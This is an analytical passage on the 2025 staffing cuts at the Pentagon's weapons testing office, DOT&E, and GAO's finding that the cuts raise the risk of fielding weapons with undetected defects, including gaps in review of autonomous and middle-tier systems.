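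The office has lost much of its staff. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 in 2025, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, examined the effects. Only 106 of the original posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the office lost fewer people than the cut in posts suggests. It later recovered to 45 posts, but its land warfare group still had only 5, down from 19.

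The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and others had merged or ended. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised post rose from about two to nearly four. This is only a rough measure of workload, because the posts include administrative staff and the dates don't match exactly.

Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A halt in work on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. Military Times reports that the office lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and that staff identified a gap in their electronic warfare expertise. Both could affect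 the review of an autonomous weapon that has to work under jamming.

The reviewer's seniority also matters. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that senior civilians had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes. The reorganisation eliminated the senior deputy director posts, and a more junior reviewer may find it harder to tell a general that a test weapon wasn't representative.

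Hegseth defended the cuts by arguing that the office had redundant functions that the law didn't require, and that removing them would save $300 million a year. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes, but it also found an increased risk of missed defects. It didn't confirm that any defect had been missed, though a year is a short time in which to discover one. Much of its evidence on the risk came from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office.

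GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee "middle tier" programmes, which use a faster route to the field. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110. Staff worried that the armed services could use that route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. If the loitering munition took it without DOT&E oversight, the argument that the differences between the tested and fielded weapons don't matter might get no review from outside the service that wanted to buy the weapon.
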